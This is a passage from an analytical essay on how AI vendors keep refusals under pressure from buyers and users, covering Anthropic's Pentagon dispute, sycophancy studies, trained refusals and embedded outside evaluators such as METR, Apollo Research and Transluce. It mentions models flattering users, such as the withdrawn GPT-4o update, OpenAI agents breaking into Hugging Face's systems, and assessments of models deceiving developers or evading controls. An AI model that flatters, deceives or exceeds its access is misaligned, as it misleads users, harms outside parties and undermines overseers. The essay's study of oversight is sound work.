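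Courts can reduce this extra threat, as Lin did when she suspended the measures in March 2026. In April, however, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation before it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war. A vendor deciding whether to refuse a government cannot know in advance how a court will rule.

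Anthropic refused anyway. It told the California court that dropping the limits would erode the purpose its founders had set it up for. Its seven founders also keep enough votes after the stock market listing to have some protection from investors who might want the military business back. Anthropic may also have expected to lose more staff and customers by giving in than by refusing. Its sales figures can't show that, because Claude was improving quickly and demand for AI was growing everywhere.

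Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon did not put investors off. The company raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. This suggests that a fast-growing vendor can survive angering a government, though a smaller company that sold mainly to defence contractors might not have.

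### Whether users want to hear no

Pressure on an AI vendor also comes from its users, who may prefer a model that agrees with them. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed thousands of comparisons in which people chose between two answers. People were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's stated views. They sometimes preferred a well-written answer that supported their mistake to one that corrected it.

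Vendors use such choices to train their models, so if people reward agreement, the model learns to agree without anyone at the company having decided that it should. Moore and colleagues found that people's private judgment similarly moved toward the side they worked for.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In experiments where people considered personal conflicts, those who got flattering answers became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends, but they rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

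OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users complained that it praised bad ideas and encouraged doubtful decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. People who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

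The quick withdrawal shows that reputation can discipline a vendor when millions of people see the same fault at once. A concession to one large buyer would be less visible. These studies also concern agreement rather than refusal, and a model that flatters its users can still decline to help them make a weapon. But people who mark down an answer for contradicting them will probably mark down a refusal too, so training on their ratings could make a model less willing to do either. Companies may be harder to flatter than individuals, since a firm that acts on bad advice bears the consequences.

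### Refusals trained into the model

Anthropic's two limits were contract clauses. The company could not see the Pentagon's requests and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. Anthropic also builds restrictions into Claude itself, as the D.C. Circuit's majority stressed, and that kind of refusal has a different weakness.

To train a model to refuse, a vendor gives it many example requests paired with the responses it wants, including refusals, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it responds the same way to new requests. After that, no one needs the courage to decline each request. A manager who fears losing an account can't quietly approve a request the way an Andersen partner could approve an accounting entry. A customer also can't change a model already in use by complaining, as Enron did to get Carl Bass removed from its account.

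A vendor can still make an exception by building a separate version. If this costs 200 a year in training, testing and upkeep, a client worth 50 a year won't get one, but a client worth 500 might. Training therefore protects a refusal well against small clients and less well against the largest, which also have the most power to do harm. Claude Gov shows that Anthropic will make special models for an important group of buyers, though it kept its two limits in those models.

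Trained refusals are also sometimes wrong, and the errors affect every customer. The CDC's requests came from people whose job was to study disease, but the commercial model could not reliably tell them from requests by someone dangerous. A vendor needs some way to correct such errors, and buyers with worse reasons will try to use it too.

Training also enforces some limits better than others. A model can learn to refuse requests for nerve agent instructions, because the danger is clear from the request. Mass surveillance is harder to recognise. An official might ask a model to match two lists of names, and the request may not show whether the lists contain suppliers or people who attended a protest. A vendor that wants to forbid a purpose rather than a type of request still needs a contract and some way to learn how the buyer uses the model.

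The main weakness of a trained refusal is that it lasts only as long as the model. Lin found that Claude does not change after the Pentagon installs it, and that Anthropic can alter it only by training a replacement. The government feared that a replacement might contain new restrictions, but the public has reason to worry that a vendor under pressure could leave out an old refusal.

The rating agencies' loss models had a similar weakness, because the agencies' wish to keep market share could affect how they designed the models. An AI vendor could weaken a refusal for all its customers in the same way, and a buyer who had asked for the change would have no reason to complain. Outsiders would notice only if somebody gave the old and new models the same requests.

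## Who checks that an AI vendor still refuses

Anyone who can buy access to an AI model can partly check whether it still refuses what its vendor says it will. A tester writes 1,000 requests that the vendor says the model will decline, sends them to the current version, and sends them again to its replacement. If the old model declined 980 and the new one declines 900, the new model is less likely to refuse, because chance alone would seldom change the count by more than about 15.

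Outsiders can test only the version on general sale. They can't reach a model built for one customer, such as Claude Gov, or see whether the vendor has switched off its filters for a buyer it wants to keep. The two limits the Pentagon objected to were contract clauses, which no test request would reveal. Checking these things requires someone to look inside the company, and the company decides who gets access and what they see.

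For years, vendors mostly let outsiders test a model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams using their own methods to test early versions of the company's models, starting with GPT-4. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

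### What Anthropic lets METR see

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the access of an employee. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

Anthropic moved first, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove information in narrowly defined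 categories. METR may publicly dispute a removal without revealing the withheld information. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues.

METR is the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier, and the others get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works on narrow questions and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier whose members will see more and can publish without approval. It also pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said when it announced the Accenture arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better.

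An earlier METR review shows how much a company can redact. For eleven weeks to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff and some fifteen interviews. The terms let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

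METR had kept the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Like a qualified audit opinion, the table shows readers where evidence is missing, but they cannot fill the gaps themselves. In a reply reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drove the speedup would give other companies a roadmap. That worry is reasonable, but it would justify removing almost anything of commercial value, and outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or Anthropic's lead.

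METR did disagree with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published the review two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. The disagreement was mild, though, and investors may have welcomed the news that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before.

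### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The research groups Apollo Research and Transluce test models for deception and similar faults. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works. The table compares two of these agreements to the one METR has with Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
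|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data or model architecture | Selected models and records; OpenAI may withhold some for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
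| Questions | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Publication | METR decides | Two reports; anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof | Transluce decides, but may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

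The information on Apollo's terms comes mainly from its own statements, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank in saying that the access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may appeal OpenAI's decisions to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

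METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. One concerns misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, and the other tests the systems that monitor its models. Within that run METR can choose what to look for. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

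Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but a firm that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has the same kind of conflict of interest as the rating analyst who hoped for a job at the bank.

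Critics mostly compared these terms with Altman's promise in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the company would know about the approach before the employee could describe a problem in detail. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

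OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. Mowshowitz, though critical, points out that nobody forced the company to admit the assessors.

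The pilots' short terms matter as much as the access. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, but it and OpenAI haven't settled the details. OpenAI could replace an evaluator it disliked without dismissing it, by letting the pilot run out and inviting another. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits of its own work essential. That right would at least let the public see whether the terms changed from one pilot to the next.

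### Nobody is checking the refusals

None of the announced assessments examines whether a vendor still refuses a customer who pays well. OpenAI says its first assessments cover alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and safeguards during training and internal use. They examine whether models deceive their developers or get around controls, and whether OpenAI would notice. No assessor on its list is assigned to check whether the limits in its Pentagon contracts are being followed.

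Anthropic's arrangement comes closer. In his essay, Amodei gave evaluators the task of verifying that a company keeps its commitments, which could include a promise to refuse. But METR can't see customer data, so it will struggle to learn what buyers ask for and receive. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, where refusals matter a great deal. Accenture's work will include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Either might find a request that the model should refuse but answers for every customer, but probably wouldn't find an exception made for one buyer.

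An evaluator could do much of the job without customer data, which there are good reasons to keep private. The vendor could list every special version of its model, every customer for whom it has relaxed a filter, and every contract that departs from its usual terms. The evaluator could then send test requests to those versions itself.

Suppose a vendor has 200 such arrangements and the evaluator checks 40 at random, the same fraction that the Gujarat colleges rechecked. If ten of the 200 break the vendor's published limits, the evaluator has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance is 20 percent. By the earlier sums, a 20 percent chance is enough to make a vendor with 1,000 to lose refuse a client worth 50, but not one worth 500. Random checks would therefore do the least to protect refusals of the biggest buyers, so the evaluator should check those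 buyers' arrangements every time.

A vendor might still leave an arrangement off the list, as Enron may have hidden Chewco's cash security from Andersen. An evaluator with access to staff and to the systems that switch filters on and off would be more likely to notice.

### Whether METR is independent

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Transluce takes no fee for its OpenAI pilot either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Neither would lose a fee if the company sent it away, so both avoid the usual form of client rent.

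*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would still fail the legal test of independence for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accounting firm would usually keep someone with close personal ties to a client off that client's audit. The PCAOB and the SEC can't observe how a friendship affects an auditor's judgment, so their rules also forbid relationships that only appear to compromise it.

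METR also accepts free tokens, the units in which vendors sell the use of their models. It used Anthropic's mostly to analyse data. Gyges says tokens on this scale are worth millions of dollars. They are useful to METR only for research, so they don't enrich anyone there, but an evaluator whose research depends on free tokens risks losing them if it offends the supplier.

Gyges's other claim about money is weaker. Gyges traces a $10 million grant to METR through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, back to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone meant the money for METR when it went to RAND. But donors have interests too. Under Anthropic's own definition of independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The definition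 leaves open how to treat an evaluator whose donors hold the equity.

The objection about staff numbers is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits. They wrote that there was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

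Gyges also complained in September that Anthropic can dismiss METR whenever it likes. Anthropic has since published its terms, but they mainly protect what METR may say. A company can dismiss its auditor too, but a listed company must then announce the departure and hire another auditor. Anthropic could in principle dismiss METR without replacing it.

METR did not always want the role it now has. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that nobody should think of it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that it had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. Its priority was to develop methods that others could use. A small research group is well suited to that work, but much less suited to being the main check on a company the size of Anthropic.

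### Giving independence a grade

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales and uses the lowest as the overall grade. Most disputes about independence treat it as something an auditor either has or lacks.

The first scale grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is for a company reviewing itself, and the next is for a second team under the same managers. Above that is a separate organisation that the company pays, as in most outside audits of algorithms. The highest grade is for an auditor that someone other than the audited company appoints and pays, and that has an enforceable right of access. METR doesn't fit neatly because Anthropic chose it but doesn't pay it.

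The second scale rates auditors on whether they rely on the same technology as the system they audit. An AI auditor built on the same model as that system is likely to share its blind spots. The calculation is the same as for two loans in a mortgage pool. If a system and its auditor each miss 10 percent of faults and the correlation between their misses is 0.9, both miss a fault 9.1 percent of the time, so the second check adds almost nothing. Adding more AI auditors doesn't help much either. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth no more than two independent ones.

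The third scale grades evidence by whether the vendor could have altered it unnoticed. A system's own account of what it did earns 0, and logs that the vendor controls earn 1. Higher grades require records that outsiders can prove are unaltered, or that nobody could have invented.

Under this system, METR's work at Anthropic would probably score no more than 1, because the evidence comes from Anthropic's own records. If METR used Claude to analyse data about Claude, and no person repeated the important steps, it could score 0. These scores seem harsh for the best access any evaluator has yet obtained, but they are a fair reminder that evaluators can lose independence by relying on a vendor's records or models, as well as by having friends on its staff.

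Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, using a human team, a second agent and the vendor's logs, would reveal 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle detect. That result depends on assumed values that nobody has measured in real audits. One assumption is that 90 percent of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's.

Their top grade for control, a 3, depends on an auditor's independence from the vendor but not from the buyer, and the pressure to drop a refusal comes from the buyer. An evaluator whom the Pentagon appointed and paid could earn a 3 for checking Anthropic's limits on military use, although the Pentagon wanted those limits removed.

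### Private verifiers with a government licence

US federal law does not yet specify who must check an AI company. In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Each company has picked its own assessors and agreed its own terms with them. OpenAI presents its programme as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The pledge requires little if pilots of six weeks and four months count towards it.

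Some people, including Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, want the government to license independent private verifiers. Under Freedman's proposal, the government would set the outcomes AI companies must achieve, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and the verifiers would test for them. A developer that chose to take part would need a certificate from a verifier, and in return would gain some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that let standards slip could lose its licence. Freedman argues that this would separate the technical facts from the political choices.

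Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a similar plan in 2023. Theirs would let the private regulator impose meaningful penalties on a developer, whereas a verifier in the Fathom version can punish a developer only by cutting off the verifier's own income. Clark's company would be among those judged, which is a reason to examine the plan closely, though giving a regulator the power to penalise his own firm seems an unlikely way to avoid regulation.

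As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, a California bill from the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would have let people report auditors' misconduct, but enrolment does not settle who chooses or pays an auditor.

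Part of the case for private verifiers is that governments may lack the staff and speed to test models that change every few months, and that several competing firms might develop better tests than one agency would. Scholl replies that rating agencies also had government recognition and competition. A verifier that wanted business would apply the least demanding rules the government allowed and compete on speed and price.

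Scholl's best point is that while someone buying a building wants a strict fire code, some buyers of AI might take a lenient certificate as a sign that the vendor puts features first, because much of the harm would fall on others. The debt collector who wants false threats written is one such buyer. Investors eventually punished Enron's auditor, but nobody in the collector's market would punish a lax verifier.

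Protection from lawsuits could make this worse. In the earlier example, a rating agency stopped refusing a client worth 80 once a competitor had taken a third of its future business. If certification halved what an AI vendor in the same position could lose, the vendor would stop refusing too. The verifier would have to raise the chance of discovery from 10 percent to more than 16 before the vendor would refuse again. A certificate that carried legal protection would also be worth having even if nobody believed it, as White argued about ratings that satisfied a rule.

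Scholl is less convincing on the remedies. He says assigning verifiers at random would destroy the competition that is supposed to make them innovate. But the Gujarat auditors were assigned to plants at random and still earned more for accurate readings. The government could recheck a sample of each verifier's work and give the better ones a larger share of the assignments. Refusals are easy to recheck because a second tester can send the same requests to the same model the next day.

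His doubt about separating facts from politics is stronger. He notes that people fight over vaccines even though tests have shown them to be safe. The dispute over Anthropic's limits was hardly about facts, since both sides knew what the limits were. A verifier could confirm that a vendor still refuses to help with mass surveillance, but it couldn't settle whether the vendor should refuse.

### Who else could pay

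*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a broader system in January, before Anthropic and OpenAI embedded anyone. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it prevents deliberate misuse of its models, and test its claims against its own policies, so refusals would be in scope. Findings would lapse automatically when the facts behind them changed, which suits refusals because they may not carry over from one model to the next. Several contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know auditing well and would also benefit from more of it.

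Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance and say that the top two are not yet feasible. The first level matches the best current practice. The second, which relies less on the company's word, is the near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

The proposed safeguards for independence resemble those in financial auditing. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The company under review would still pay for the review. An appendix covers the risks of this "auditee pays" model, and the paper calls for urgent exploration of alternatives.

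Insurers might check, because they lose money when a vendor they cover has to pay for harm. Suppose an insurer covers a vendor for $500 million, and a good evaluator would cut the yearly chance of a full claim from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. The evaluator would save the insurer $2 million a year on average, so the insurer would have reason to pay up to that amount. But it would care only about harm that courts make the vendor pay for. If a police force could use a model to track demonstrators and nobody could sue the vendor, the insurer would have no reason to check that the model refuses. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require their own AI suppliers to carry explicit cover.

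A compulsory levy, like the fee that funds the PCAOB, wouldn't depend on lawsuits. A levy of a tenth of 1 percent on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $16 million. At $500,000 a year for each evaluator, including overheads, that would pay for about 65 people over those six months, compared with METR's six. No vendor could reduce its payment by objecting to a finding. But whoever controls the money could still cut the evaluators' budget, as the SEC did to the PCAOB.

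Governments could also fund evaluators directly from a common pool, one of the alternatives Anthropic says it would prefer to paying Accenture. This would work well for most refusals, since a health ministry or a state regulator gains nothing if a debt collector's model writes false threats. But when the refusals limit military use and surveillance, the government is the customer that wants them relaxed. A pool for those checks would need a board that the defence department can't appoint or dismiss, and evaluators with security clearance to test the versions the department uses.
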